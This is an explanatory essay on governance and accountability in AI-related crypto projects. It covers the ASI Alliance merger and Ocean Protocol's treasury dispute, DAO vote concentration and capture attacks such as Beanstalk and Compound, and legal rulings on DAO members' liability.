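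Bittensor's list of upgrades on 11 November included no completed or upcoming launch of the governance system. It did include an October release that let subnet owners choose how to divide their rewards, and the next numbered release, which would add service credits and wallets designed to resist quantum computers. A launch of the governance system in the following three weeks is possible but unlikely, because the developers had been announcing much smaller changes in advance. Steeves had said that decentralised governance would arrive before the end of 2026, which was less than a month after those three weeks.

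## Who controls money held for a token community? The dispute in the ASI Alliance

Bittensor's holders had no vote on their network's rules, but many holders of the ASI Alliance's tokens voted on a plan to merge three projects' tokens into one, which was approved in April 2024. Ocean Protocol left the alliance 18 months later, and its former partner Fetch.ai accused it of selling more than $100 million of tokens meant for its community. The merger vote had given holders no control over that money.

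### Three tokens into one

Fetch.ai runs a platform for AI agents, SingularityNET a marketplace for AI services, and Ocean Protocol an exchange for data. ITWeb Africa's *Fetch.ai, Ocean Protocol and SingularityNET Unite to Create Artificial Superintelligence Alliance* (2024) carried their joint announcement, in which they valued their tokens at a combined $7.6 billion. Fetch.ai would rename its token from FET to ASI and raise the total supply to 2.63 billion. Holders of SingularityNET's token, AGIX, and Ocean's token, OCEAN, would swap theirs for ASI at fixed rates, so 1,000 OCEAN would become about 433 ASI.

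Each project approved the merger differently, according to Mayer Brown's *Three-Body Problem* (2024). The exchange rates in the table come from Fetch.ai's *$ASI Token Merger Approved!* (2024).

| | FET | AGIX | OCEAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ASI for each token** | 1 | 0.433350 | 0.433226 |
| **Votes held** | Three | One | None |
| **Who could vote?** | People who had staked FET | Holders on the Ethereum and Cardano blockchains | Nobody |
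| **Share in favour** | 99.6–99.8% | At least the required supermajority | – |
| **Turnout** | 44–45% of staked FET | Unclear | – |

FET holders voted first on renaming their token and increasing its supply, then on admitting AGIX and OCEAN. The blockchain's records appear in Valopers' *ASI-01*, *ASI-02* and *ASI-03* (all 2024). Only people who had staked their FET, locking it up to help secure the network, could vote. If they didn't vote, their tokens followed the vote of the validator they had staked with. Turnout still only just passed the 40% quorum, so for more than half of the staked FET, neither the holder nor the validator voted.

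Hardly anyone voted no, so the quorum was the only real obstacle. Token holders cast about 242 million FET in the vote on OCEAN, and the vote would have failed if they had cast 21 million fewer.

OCEAN's holders did not vote because, according to a post on Binance, Ocean had already given up control over the creation of its tokens. Ocean Protocol's *The Ocean Token* dates this to mid-2023. The argument makes some sense, since holders could decide for themselves whether to swap. But one wallet held about half of all OCEAN for the whole community, and somebody had to decide on everyone's behalf whether to swap those tokens.

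The merger differed slightly from the one FET and AGIX holders had approved. In June 2024, Fetch.ai's *Artificial Superintelligence Alliance Update on ASI Token Merger* announced that AGIX and OCEAN would move into FET from 1 July and that the ASI ticker would come later. The Block's *Ocean Protocol withdraws from AI token alliance with Fetch.ai and SingularityNET* reported that most exchanges were still trading the token as FET in October 2025.

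### What stayed with the founders

The alliance's governing council consisted of four founders. The ASI Alliance's *Leadership and Governance* names Ben Goertzel of SingularityNET as chief executive and Humayun Sheikh of Fetch.ai as chairman, with Bruce Pon and Trent McConaghy representing Ocean. Ocean therefore had half the seats, although its tokens would make up about 23% of the combined supply and its holders had not voted.

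Under the plan Mayer Brown examined, admitting another project, creating more tokens or changing the council's constitution would need a two-thirds vote of the four-person council and a majority vote of token holders. At least three council members would have to agree, so Pon and McConaghy could together have blocked any of these decisions. Each of the three foundations would then have to ratify the result. Mayer Brown could not see how a foundation would consult its own community at that point, because the token that identified the community's members would have disappeared.

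The foundations kept their own treasuries, staff and leaders, and had few obligations to work together. Neither they nor the council owed token holders a fiduciary duty. The holders had approved a common currency but gained no say over how each project used its money or whether it could leave.

This made it simple for Ocean to leave. On 9 October 2025 it sent the alliance's company a notice that removed the directors it had appointed and ended its membership. Ocean said on its blog that it wanted independent funding and would use some profits from spin-off companies to buy and destroy OCEAN tokens, reducing the supply. The alliance's first response was mild: "Alignment is vital in any evolving partnership. Transitions are natural."

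### Following the tokens

The evidence about the community's tokens comes from three sources. ASI Alliance's *To the ASI & Ocean Communities* collects Ocean's own written statements. CryptoSlate's *Crypto’s flagship AI project fractures* summarises the complaint Fetch.ai later filed in court. The blockchain analysts at Bubblemaps (2025) traced the transfers.

| Date | What happened | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
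| **May 2023** | Ocean created 719.1 million OCEAN, 51% of the supply, in a multisig "for community incentives" | Ocean's technical note, quoted by the ASI Alliance |
| **April 2024** | The three projects said that around 700 million OCEAN would still fund incentives after the merger | Their joint Vision Paper, quoted by the ASI Alliance |
| **27–30 June 2025** | OceanDAO moved its assets to Ocean Expeditions, a new entity in the Cayman Islands | Ocean confirms the move; the exact dates are from the complaint |
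| **From about 1 July 2025** | 661.2 million OCEAN became 286.5 million FET | Ocean confirms the amount of OCEAN; the amount of FET is from the complaint |
| **By 14 October 2025** | Nearly 270 million FET had gone to the exchange Binance or to a broker | Blockchain records, as read by Bubblemaps |

The amount of FET in the complaint matches the official exchange rate exactly, so Ocean Expeditions got the same terms as anyone else. But the swap was unusually large and gave one entity about 11% of the merged token's planned supply.

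When Ocean left the alliance, it said that about 81% of all OCEAN had moved to FET. More than half of that came from the community's wallet, so the figure is weaker evidence of broad support for the merger than it might seem. Outside that wallet, about 64% of OCEAN had moved.

The FET started to move within days. BlockEden.xyz (2026) reports that between 3 and 14 July, 21 million FET went to Binance and 55 million to an address linked to GSR Markets, a firm that arranges private trades. GSR later received another 90 million. According to Unchained, the whole 286 million was worth $191 million, and the nearly 270 million that reached Binance or a broker was worth $120 million.

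A transfer to an exchange or broker usually comes before a sale, but doesn't prove that one happened. The plaintiffs allege that Ocean sold about 263 million FET, while Ocean says Ocean Expeditions raised about $22.4 million. These figures are hard to reconcile. On 21 October, a wallet linked to Ocean sent Binance 16 million FET worth $4.2 million, or about 26 cents each. Even at that price, which was well below July's, 263 million FET would have been worth almost $69 million. Perhaps the broker bought at a steep discount, Ocean Expeditions swapped some tokens for other assets, or much of the FET was still unsold. Blockchain records can't show which explanation is right because they don't include the terms of private trades.

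### Keys without names

On 21 October 2025 Sheikh offered $250,000 to anyone who could identify the people who signed for OceanDAO's wallets and show their links to Ocean's foundation. He had chaired a council with two of Ocean's founders and could look up every transfer, but he did not know who had approved them. The public record of transfers did not make the signers accountable, because nobody had to disclose who had signed or why.

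Sheikh also objected that Ocean had split the FET between 30 wallets, and Pon published a defence of the split a week later. Splitting a treasury can limit the damage if a thief gets one key, but it can also make the money harder to trace. In this case, analysts traced it within about three months.

Ocean said that Pon was the sole director of Ocean Expeditions and one of several keyholders. In its note, the alliance asked who had chosen the other keyholders, how long they would serve and how anybody could remove them. It also asked for evidence of any vote that authorised the swap or the sales, and for the last decision OceanDAO had made as a DAO since its grants programme ended. It proposed an independent review with a time limit.

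These were good questions, but the ASI Alliance could have asked them sooner. According to its own website, OCEAN holders voted through OceanDAO on funding and the project's plans.

The legal form of Ocean Expeditions is unclear. *Ocean Protocol Denies Token Theft Allegations as ASI Alliance Rift Deepens* (Okoth, 2025) calls it a legal trust, but the alliance asked for its register of shareholders, which implies that it is a company. If it is a trust, somebody should be able to enforce its trustees' duties, whereas the sole director of a company owes duties mainly to the company. "The community" might have no rights against either the trustees or the director.

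### *Fetch Compute v. Pon*

A settlement looked possible for a few days. According to the timeline on Bubblemaps, the news site Cointelegraph posted on 24 October that Ocean would return about $120 million of FET. Three days later, Ocean's foundation declared that the tokens belonged to Ocean Expeditions.

Fetch.ai and three token holders sued in federal court in New York on 4 November 2025. The case, *Fetch Compute, Inc. v. Pon*, number 1:25-cv-09210, is before Judge Dale Ho. The defendants are Ocean's foundation, Ocean Expeditions, OceanDAO, Pon, McConaghy and a third co-founder, Christina Pon. The plaintiffs want to represent other holders in a class action.

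The plaintiffs accuse the defendants of fraud, conspiracy, breach of contract and violating New York's consumer protection law. They rely on promissory estoppel, a rule that lets courts enforce a promise others reasonably relied on, even without a contract. Besides damages, they want the court to undo transactions and make the defendants hand over their gains.

The plaintiffs argue that Ocean described OceanDAO as "fully decentralized and autonomous", with programs that would pay rewards to contributors, and that holders approved the merger on that basis. They say a small group could in fact move the tokens without asking anyone. Ed Dartley, a lawyer for the plaintiffs, told CryptoSlate that the defendants had "reaped millions of dollars that should have gone to the community."

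Ocean calls the accusations false and libellous. Its main legal defence is that neither OceanDAO nor Ocean Expeditions signed the merger agreement, so neither owed the alliance anything. Preston Byrne, the foundation's lawyer, said the lawsuit seemed "designed for consumption on social media".

The missing signatures are a serious problem for the contract claim, because a contract doesn't usually bind someone who never agreed to it. They help Ocean less against the claim based on the promise, because Ocean's foundation was one of the three members that agreed to the Vision Paper, which described to voters what would happen to the community's tokens. If OceanDAO was independent, the foundation was describing the future of money it did not control. If the foundation could speak for OceanDAO, the claim that they were separate looks weak. Pon's several roles make it easier to believe that the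 foundation could speak for OceanDAO, but the plaintiffs still have to prove it.

As a plaintiff, Fetch.ai will struggle to show that it thought a program alone controlled the money. The Vision Paper said that the tokens sat in "multisigs and vesting contracts", and a blockchain company knows that people hold the keys to a multisig. Fetch.ai has a better case that it trusted the keyholders to spend the money on incentives. Ocean could reply that raising cash for its community is a kind of incentive, or at least that nobody had defined the word narrowly enough to exclude it.

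Damages would also be hard to calculate. FET fell by about 3.8% after Ocean announced its departure. It fell by more than 10% around the time Fetch.ai pressed its legal threats, according to The Defiant's *FET Drops Over 10% as Fetchai Pushes Legal Action Against Ocean Protocol*. Some of the holders' losses may therefore come from the dispute rather than the sales.

The court may never decide the dispute. On 25 February 2026 the founders and OceanDAO argued that it had no jurisdiction over them (Ruscoe, 2026, *$100M AI Token Dump Suit Can't Be Heard In NY, Founders Say*). An American court generally has jurisdiction only over defendants who have a connection to the place where the court sits. The founders live in Romania and Germany, and they said that the court had no jurisdiction over a decentralised organisation either.

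If the argument succeeds, it won't show that Ocean treated its community properly. The plaintiffs could try again in another country, but they would first have to work out which one. A DAO may not have a registered office where people can sue it, as an ordinary company does. The structure that lets a community organise across borders can therefore also leave it with no obvious court when its money disappears. The latest article listed in Law360's *Fetch Compute, Inc. et al v. Pon et al* (2025) is about the February argument, and there seems to have been no ruling by early December 2026.

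### Who speaks for the holders?

Fetch.ai also had tokens intended for other people. It managed a "bridge", a program that gave out FET in return for OCEAN. When Ocean left the alliance, 37,334 addresses still held about 270 million OCEAN that their owners had not swapped but could exchange through the bridge.

The alliance's directors suspended the bridge. In the ASI Alliance's *From the Board of Directors of Superintelligence Alliance LTD*, they called this a precaution while they took legal advice about Ocean's apparent breach of contract. They were also asking whether a community vote could decide what to do with 110 million FET that had not yet gone into the bridge. Ocean's foundation maintained that the merger agreement required Fetch.ai to put those tokens into it.

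A proposal to destroy those tokens then went to Fetch.ai's voters. Polkachu's *Burn Remaining 110 Million FET Tokens* reproduces the text, which argues that Ocean's departure had ended the agreement, that the tokens belonged to nobody, and that OCEAN's holders would lose nothing by staying in their own ecosystem. It adds that OCEAN's holders need not be consulted, because Ocean had not held a governance vote on joining in 2024.

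The voters also stood to gain from destroying the 110 million FET, because their own tokens would become a larger share of the total at the expense of people who could no longer swap. At 26 cents each, the tokens were worth about $29 million. This is much less than the sum in the lawsuit, but the conflict is similar, since in both cases the people with the keys or the votes could decide how far to honour a promise made to others. The alliance at least proposed a vote, though these voters were the wrong people to decide the matter.

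Nobody else has an obvious mandate to represent the holders. Pon controls the entity that owns the treasury, but there is no sign that holders elected him. Sheikh speaks for a company that competes with Ocean for the holders' money. SingularityNET is not a plaintiff, and Goertzel told CryptoSlate that he was "very unpleasantly surprised" by Ocean but would leave the legal questions to lawyers.

A class action can fill this kind of gap, because a judge decides whether the named plaintiffs are fit to represent the rest. But the group Fetch.ai had in mind differs from the community that Ocean made its promise to. In a notice on 20 October 2025, Fetch.ai addressed people who had bought FET or converted to it. This left out anyone who had kept only OCEAN, as well as contributors who held neither token but had hoped to earn the rewards. Damages for the fall in FET's price would compensate investors,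 and the programme of community incentives could still receive nothing.

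## How concentrated token votes are, and how they are captured

Fetch.ai's merger votes had a turnout of 44–45%, which is high for a token vote even though it counts only staked FET. *Systematizing DAO Governance*, a November 2026 survey by Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues, reports that in a typical DAO, the votes on a proposal amount to about 4% of all tokens, and two delegates hold at least half of the voting power that holders have assigned to themselves or others.

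### Two delegates with half the votes

Madhwal and colleagues began with all 7,864 organisations on Tally, a website that tracks votes held on blockchains. They removed tests, duplicates and groups with no proposals, then kept only DAOs whose tokens they could match to a price record. The price requirement cut the sample from 636 to 80, and further checks left 54. The survey therefore provides little evidence about tokens that hardly anyone trades, and it omits DAOs that vote only on Snapshot. The table gives the median DAO's figures, based on voting power on 5 October 2026 and up to 20 recent proposals.

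| Measure | Median DAO |
|---|---|
| **Largest delegate's share of delegated votes** | 42% |
| **Five largest delegates' share** | 89% |
| **Ten largest delegates' share** | 98% |
| **Fewest delegates who together hold half** | 2 |
| **Voters on a recent proposal, compared with registered delegates** | 3.2% |
| **Votes on a recent proposal, compared with all tokens** | 4.3% |

The fourth measure is the Nakamoto coefficient, the smallest number of voters who together hold a majority of the votes. If five delegates hold 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10% of the votes, the coefficient is 2, because the top two hold 55%. *SoK* (2025), a survey of ways to measure decentralisation, notes that some researchers set the threshold at 51% instead of just over half.

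Another common measure, the Gini coefficient, runs from 0, when everyone holds the same amount, to almost 1, when one holder has nearly everything. *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) found Gini coefficients above 0.94 for voting power in every DAO it examined. But the Gini coefficient is a poor guide to capture. A DAO in which two people each held half the votes would score 0, while one with hundreds of strong delegates could score close to 1 if thousands of other registered delegates had no support.

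The Nakamoto coefficient, here the number of delegates needed to hold a majority of delegated votes, separates the same DAOs more usefully. It was 1 at ENS, which runs a system of names for blockchain accounts, 13 at the lending platform Compound and 16 at the exchange Uniswap. *Are Crypto Ecosystems (De)centralizing?* (2025) points out that the coefficient does not show how votes are spread outside the top group. It can also overstate how many people an attacker needs, because most votes go unused and a minority of all votes can win.

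Quorums should protect a DAO from decisions by a tiny minority, but in 24 of the 54 DAOs that Madhwal and colleagues studied, the largest delegate could meet the quorum alone. In 11 others, the quorum was higher than all the delegated votes combined, so nothing could pass until more holders delegated.

These figures show who could control a vote, but not whether anyone has abused that power. A delegate with 42% may represent thousands of satisfied token holders, and meeting a quorum doesn't guarantee a majority. Addresses also don't correspond exactly to people, because one person can use several and an organisation can vote through one.

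On Cardano, one of the two blockchains on which SingularityNET's holders voted on the merger, a respectable turnout can represent a small share of all tokens. According to DRepTalk's *Cardano Governance Analytics*, named representatives cast 70% of the voting power entrusted to them on a typical decision in late 2026. But holders had entrusted them with only 14.7% of the ada (Cardano's token) in circulation, so the votes amounted to about 10% of it. Six representatives usually cast half of those votes. Nearly twice as much ada was assigned to a default option that always abstains.

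It is less clear whether concentration harms a project's success. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization Governance* finds that concentration slows a platform's growth, though less so on large platforms or where tokens are hard to sell. Madhwal and colleagues found that more valuable DAOs had more delegates and token holders, but their votes were not clearly spread more evenly. The comparison covered only 28 DAOs, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

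### What is known about AI tokens

Nobody seems to have measured vote concentration across AI projects with a single method. *AI-Based Crypto Tokens* (Mafrur, 2025) compares ten AI tokens by their technology, uses and business models. It lists voting or governance among the uses of only four: those of Fetch.ai, SingularityNET, Ocean Protocol and the computing network Render. Nine of the ten projects run most of their AI outside the blockchain, where a vote cannot directly control it. Mafrur concludes that many projects copy the structure of centralised AI services and add token payments and governance.

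Ordinary Bittensor holders had no vote even when the network still had a Senate, yet Mafrur describes it as a network whose holders make decisions collectively. A survey that relies on such descriptions can't show who has power, so the records of individual projects are more useful. For example, Ocean's community wallet held more than half of all OCEAN in 2023, so the Nakamoto coefficient for token holdings was 1.

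*On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) covers 48 DAOs, including the one that manages Botto, an AI artist. Botto's token holders vote on Snapshot, and a trusted party then has to carry out the result. Someone who bought most of the tokens could therefore win every vote and still fail to take the DAO's money if the trusted party refused to cooperate.

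### Buterin's case against coin voting

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, has criticised token voting, which he calls coin voting, since at least 2017. That year he cited a turnout of 4.5% in an Ethereum poll and 17% for a winning vote on the BitShares network, according to Finance Magnates' *Vitalik Buterin*. His 2018 post *Governance, Part 2*, subtitled "Plutocracy Is Still Bad", discussed EOS, a blockchain whose token holders elect the operators of its computers. The operators' rewards had reached about $400 million a year, and he thought the competition for their positions had become part of the economic rivalry between the United States and China.

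Buterin makes his fullest argument against coin voting in a 2021 essay, *Moving beyond coin voting governance*. He accepts that networks need some way to fund shared work and approve upgrades, but he objects to basing votes on money. Dale, in *Tokens Don't Make a Democracy*, reports Buterin's plea to stop treating coin voting as "the only legitimate form of governance decentralization."

Rich holders can outvote everyone else, and small holders have little reason to study proposals. Small holders are also cheap to bribe. Suppose a bad decision would cost a small holder $200, but their vote has one chance in 10,000 of changing the result. Selling the vote then costs them an expected two cents, so they expect to gain by accepting a one-dollar bribe. If enough holders accept, the bad decision passes and costs each of them $200.

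Someone who owns a token has both a vote and a reason to protect the token's value. Buterin's most original objection is that a loan can separate the two, which he calls unbundling. FXStreet's *Vitalik thinks token based decentralized governance is holding DeFi back* (2021) quotes him as writing that the borrower gains "governance power without economic interest", while the lender keeps the economic interest and loses the power.

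The separation of votes from financial stake can be hard to see. *Votes as buy orders*, a proposal on an Ethereum research forum, describes an exchange that pays customers interest on their deposited tokens and recovers the cost by using the tokens to vote for its own benefit. The customers may not realise they have sold their votes. An attacker could also buy tokens and bet the same amount on a fall in their price. If the price fell, the gain on the bet would cancel the loss on the tokens, so the attacker would have votes but no financial stake in the outcome.

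Something like the exchange example had already happened in 2020, when several exchanges used their customers' deposits to help the entrepreneur Justin Sun take control of Steem, a blockchain for social media. Many of its users left for a copy called Hive. Buterin mentions the takeover as a warning in the 2021 essay. The Block's *Vitalik Buterin calls for 'different and better' DAOs beyond token-holder voting* (2026) reported in January that he still considered the usual DAO design inefficient and vulnerable to capture.

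### What it costs to win a vote

Suppose a DAO has 1,000,000 tokens worth $10 each and a treasury of $20 million. A proposal would send the whole treasury to an attacker's account, and holders cast 50,000 votes against it. If nobody else votes in favour, the attacker needs 50,001 votes, which cost about $500,000. Even if the tokens became worthless afterwards, the attacker would make about $19.5 million.

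The DAO may also have a quorum. If N is the number of votes against and Q is the number of votes needed for a quorum that counts both sides, the attacker needs whichever of these is larger:

N + 1 votes, to win

Q − N votes, to meet the quorum

If the quorum is 100,000 votes, the attacker's 50,001 are still enough because the opponents' votes also count towards the quorum. If only votes in favour counted, the attacker would need 100,000 tokens, which would cost about $1 million. Both sums are small compared with the treasury.

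Higher turnout offers only limited protection. If every other holder voted against the theft, the attacker would need just over half of all tokens, which would cost about $5 million at the current price. Buying that many would push the price up sharply, though, and holders might refuse to sell once they realised why someone was buying. The DAO is in danger mainly because its treasury is worth twice as much as all its tokens.

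Borrowing tokens is cheaper still. At 10% annual interest, borrowing $500,000 of tokens for a week costs about $960. The borrower normally has to deposit other assets as security but gets those assets back by returning the tokens. If the theft makes the tokens worthless, the lender bears the loss.

### Beanstalk: a billion dollars for a few seconds

On 17 April 2022 an attacker took $182 million from Beanstalk, a project that issued a digital currency meant to stay worth one dollar. *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025) reconstructs the attack. Beanstalk's emergency procedure let a two-thirds majority carry out a proposal once it had been public for 24 hours. The attacker submitted a malicious proposal and waited a day.

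The attacker then took out a flash loan of $1 billion. A flash loan needs no security because the borrower must repay it within the same blockchain transaction, or the whole transaction, including the loan, is cancelled. Beanstalk gave people votes as soon as they acquired tokens. In one transaction, the attacker used the loan to obtain about 80% of the votes, passed the proposal, emptied the treasury and repaid the lender.

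Holders had no chance to vote against the attacker's billion dollars, because the votes behind the proposal existed for only a few seconds, although the proposal itself had been public for a day. After the costs of the loan and the trades, the attacker kept less than half of what Beanstalk lost. Nobody seems to have identified the attacker publicly. Beanstalk raised new money and restarted that August with a multisig controlling its program.

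### Compound: four months of buying and 34 minutes of voting

Winning the Compound vote of July 2024 took much more patience. A group led by a trader known as Humpy wanted Compound's DAO to put 499,000 of its COMP tokens, worth about $24 million, into an investment vault the group had set up. Token holders had already rejected two similar proposals, and the number of votes against had fallen each time.

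Pahari and colleagues traced the votes to 29 addresses, which had received about 564,000 COMP from four exchanges over the previous four months. The group behind these addresses also voted with 118,000 COMP borrowed from Compound itself, whose treasury it was targeting. Members of Compound's forum had suspected that the group held about 325,000 tokens, less than half the true number.

For most of the voting period, the third proposal also seemed to be failing. Then, in the last 34 minutes, the group cast about 564,000 votes, 82% of all those in favour. The proposal passed by fewer than 50,000 votes. The 682,191 votes in favour represented only about 7% of all COMP.

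The COMP the group had bought was worth around $27 million, more than the $24 million it was asking for. The plan could still have made sense, because buyers keep their tokens after a vote. The cost of buying votes is any fall in the tokens' price, plus the cost of tying up the money.

The money was never transferred, because Compound's program delayed approved proposals by two days, and in that time Humpy agreed to cancel this one in return for a plan to share part of Compound's reserves with people who staked COMP. Compound's holders later voted to give someone a veto over future proposals. Pahari and colleagues call the episode an attack, but the group had followed Compound's rules and won a concession for holders like itself, which at a company might be called shareholder activism.

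### Waiting periods

Snapshots stop people from voting with flash loans because borrowers must repay within one transaction, so they cannot hold the tokens when the program counts them and still have them later. But snapshots do little to stop someone who can buy tokens for four months beforehand.

A delay before a decision takes effect gives everyone else time to respond. Pahari and colleagues selected the 48 DAOs in May 2024 from those with the largest treasuries on Ethereum. Of the 24 that voted directly on the blockchain, nine had no delay after a vote, and the others waited one to three days. Madhwal and colleagues write that a delay is useful only if someone notices the problem and has the power to stop the proposal. Beanstalk's 24-hour delay did not help because nobody acted during it.

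Late voting is easier to deal with. Angle, Origin and Frax extend the vote by two days if a proposal reaches its quorum late, and Lido accepts only votes against a proposal on the last day. The other 44 DAOs had no such protection. Pahari and colleagues think either rule would probably have defeated the Compound proposal.

These delays also slow down repairs. In September 2021 Compound's holders approved an upgrade with a bug that gave away COMP by mistake. The fix had to go through the same governance process as any other proposal while the faulty program was running. An AI network with a dangerous fault would face the same problem.

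### Veto councils bring the stewards back

A veto council can cancel a proposal that has passed. Pahari and colleagues examined ten attempts to capture a DAO by acquiring tokens. Five failed, and in all five a trusted party had the power to veto the proposal or refuse to carry it out. Only one of the successful attacks, at Yuan Finance, seems to have faced such a party, and the person with the veto didn't use it. Ten cases are too few to measure how well vetoes work, but they suggest that vetoes help.

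The drawback of a veto is that its holder can overrule the voters. At the lending platform Venus, a majority voted for a proposal that would have handed over control of the treasury, and the veto holder cancelled it. This was probably the right decision, but a council with the same power could also cancel a proposal to replace its own members.

Token voting was supposed to make stewards like the members of a veto council unnecessary. The questions about Anthropic's trustees apply to these members too: who appointed them, what they have to explain, and how anyone can remove them. SuperRare, a marketplace for digital art, addresses these questions reasonably by having token holders elect its multisig signers and requiring candidates to prove their identity.

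A narrow veto is safer than a broad one, because the power to pause a program for a few days can do much less damage if misused than the power to rewrite it. In November 2023 the lending platform Aave paused some of its markets after learning of a security flaw, and left the recovery to its ordinary governance process. A DAO could limit its council to cancelling payments above a certain size, require it to publish reasons, and have its powers expire each year unless token holders renewed them.

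### Delegates, and whether to pay them

If delegates vote reliably, an attacker has to outvote more than a handful of opponents. However, the survey figures suggest that delegation also concentrates power. Delegates also do not always vote. On Cardano, 847 delegates held voting power in late 2026, but only 200 had voted in about the previous two months.

Cardano's delegates receive no direct pay. If they don't vote for about 100 days, they become inactive and their votes stop counting towards the system's thresholds. Beyond that, holders can only complain or choose another delegate, according to *Cardano's Voltaire Governance* (2026). The paper warns that unpaid work may put off good representatives who can't afford it, and that it favours people with an outside reason to take part, such as employees or large holders of ada.

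*Rewarding Informed Voting in PoS Governance* (Beccuti and Schneider, 2026) proves that paying delegates has limits. In its model, delegates care only about pay and the cost of their own research. More research makes them more likely to judge a proposal correctly and also attracts more votes to them. The system has no measure of whether a proposal was good, so it can base payments only on which side won and on research effort, estimated from voting power.

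Beccuti and Schneider prove that no payment rule can give delegates a financial reason to vote honestly in every situation unless good and bad proposals are equally likely. Suppose that most proposals are good and most delegates have done little research, so their best guess is to vote yes whatever they find. Their votes then contain no information that could confirm what a more careful delegate has found. If voting no pays more, the careful delegate earns more by voting no even after finding that the proposal is good. If voting yes pays more, the delegate earns more by voting yes even after finding that it is bad. Only equal pay avoids both problems, but it gives the delegate no financial reason to vote honestly.

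Their other theorem concerns a fixed budget. Each delegate judges correctly with probability ½ + x, where x is the amount of research and can be at most ½. Let E be the total research that the budget can pay for and M the number of delegates, who all do the same amount. If good and bad proposals are equally likely, the chance of a correct decision is at most roughly:

½ + 0.8 × E ÷ √M

If E is 1, the budget could pay for two delegates who are always right. The table shows the most the budget can achieve if delegates share it equally.

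| Delegates | Best possible chance of a correct decision |
|---|---|
| 11 | 75% |
| 101 | 58% |
| 1,001 | 53% |

With a thousand delegates, the DAO would do little better than tossing a coin. The theorem doesn't apply if a few delegates do most of the research, so a DAO might get better decisions by properly paying a small group, which would look a lot like a board.

Beccuti and Schneider, who work at the Cardano Foundation, also found a rule that improves on paying delegates in proportion to their voting power. It pays only delegates on the winning side, and only if that side includes a majority of delegates. When all delegates have done the same amount of research, each has a reason to vote honestly if the others do. But they could also earn the money by all agreeing to vote yes without reading anything, and the theory doesn't predict which would happen. Honest voting would be more likely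 if delegates cared about their network, but they may care about their own grants instead.

*Votes as buy orders* describes another remedy, in which anyone voting for a proposal must also offer to buy more tokens at slightly below the current price. Supporters of a disastrous proposal might then have to buy out its opponents. Optimism, a network built on Ethereum, divides its decisions between a house where each token has a vote and another where each person does, according to The Defiant. An attacker can't buy votes in the second house on an exchange, but the network has to decide who counts as a person.

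### Captured votes and conflicted boards

OpenAI's directors have conflicts of interest too, including shares in a company that sells to OpenAI. But they are publicly known, they owe a duty of loyalty, and an attorney general can take them to court. Someone who captures a token vote may be anonymous, usually owes the other holders no such duty, and can leave within minutes. A court can sometimes cancel a contract that a conflicted board approved, but stolen tokens are very hard to recover once they have been moved.

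Conflicts of interest on boards are harder to see. Anyone could watch Compound's late votes arrive, but outsiders may need years and a lawsuit to learn how a director's private interests affected a decision. A conflicted board can also do damage slowly, through a series of decisions that each look reasonable.

Han argues that DAOs reduce the old conflict between owners and managers but keep the one between large and small holders. Company law has tools for the latter. Delaware's courts, for instance, can hold a controlling shareholder to a fiduciary duty when a deal benefits that shareholder at the others' expense. A board can also ask a director with a conflict of interest to leave the room. A DAO could adopt a similar rule, which would suit Bittensor's planned reviewers because they would vote on changes to their own income. The rule would be much harder to enforce on ordinary token holders,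 because a large holder told not to vote could move the tokens to unrecognised wallets before the next snapshot.

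## Who can be held legally liable for a DAO's acts and for a jointly trained model

Many DAOs have never formed a legal entity that someone who loses money through the DAO's carelessness could sue. Federal judges in California have taken the view that people who run a business together without forming a company may each owe all of its debts, although some founders expected the lack of a legal entity to protect everyone involved.

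### Partners by accident

Under California law, two or more people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners form a partnership "whether or not the persons intend to form a partnership". Two friends who sell cakes at a market and split the takings are partners, even if they have never discussed it. They can avoid this by forming a company.

Partners normally have joint and several liability, so a claimant can collect the whole debt from any one of them. Suppose a court orders a DAO with 1,000 members to pay $10 million, and the claimant can identify only one member, an investment fund. The fund has to pay the full $10 million and then try to recover $10,000 from each of the other 999 members, whom it may never find. Claimants therefore have the most reason to sue members who are rich and publicly identified.

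A court can also treat a DAO as an unincorporated association, a looser category for groups with a common purpose. Claimants can sue the association in its own name, but whether its members are also liable for its debts depends on the kind of association and on what the members did.

### One platform, two lawsuits

The first two rulings concern bZx, a platform for crypto trading and lending. A company controlled by its founders, Kyle Kistner and Tom Bean, ran bZx until August 2021 and then handed it to a DAO. Kistner said on a public call that there would be nothing the founders could do when regulators asked them to comply, because "we've given it all to the community".

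Less than three months later, a hacker emailed one of bZx's developers a Word document containing malicious software. The hacker used it to get the developer's private key and then took about $55 million of users' tokens. The DAO approved a compensation plan, but users alleged that full repayment would take thousands of years. Nineteen of them, who had lost a total of $1.7 million, sued for negligence.

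In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), Judge Larry Burns of the US District Court for the Southern District of California ruled that the users had alleged enough to treat the DAO as a partnership. Token holders could propose and vote on decisions, including whether to share out the treasury among themselves, much as a company pays dividends. The founders' side objected that the holders' powers were narrow and that making them all liable without limit would radically change the law. Burns replied that the people behind bZx could have registered the DAO as a company with limited liability but chose not to.

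On this reasoning, anyone who held a bZx token was a partner, including someone who had bought $10 worth and never voted. Burns kept Kistner and two investment firms in the case because they had allegedly taken part in decisions, which only token holders could do. He dismissed the founders' two companies because nobody had alleged that they held tokens. He also dismissed Bean, although he had found enough to treat Bean as a partner. The platform's terms of use did not block the claim, because the link to them was at the bottom of a web page, below at least 18 others, and users never had to click to agree.

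The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, sued the same DAO under its new name, Ooki, accusing it of running an illegal trading platform without checking customers' identities. Proskauer's *From Code to Consequence* explains that the CFTC defined the DAO's members as token holders who had voted, and that it asked the court to let it deliver the legal papers through the help chat box and discussion forum on the DAO's website.

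In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO* (2023), four outside groups filed arguments against the CFTC's approach, but nobody appeared for the DAO. Judge William Orrick of the US District Court for the Northern District of California therefore took the CFTC's factual allegations as true. He held that the DAO was an unincorporated association, and so a "person" who could break commodities law. He ordered it to pay $643,542 and permanently banned it from trading, according to Crowdfund Insider's *CFTC Claims Precedent Setting Legal Victory in Ooki DAO Litigation*.

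The Ooki case is limited evidence that a DAO's members are personally liable. Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* noted that the judgment did not make any individual member pay, though the CFTC could still bring charges against individuals. Kramer Levin's *Ooki DAO Default Judgment* found it unclear whether the judge's description of the members was meant to decide who was liable or only whether the CFTC had delivered its papers properly.

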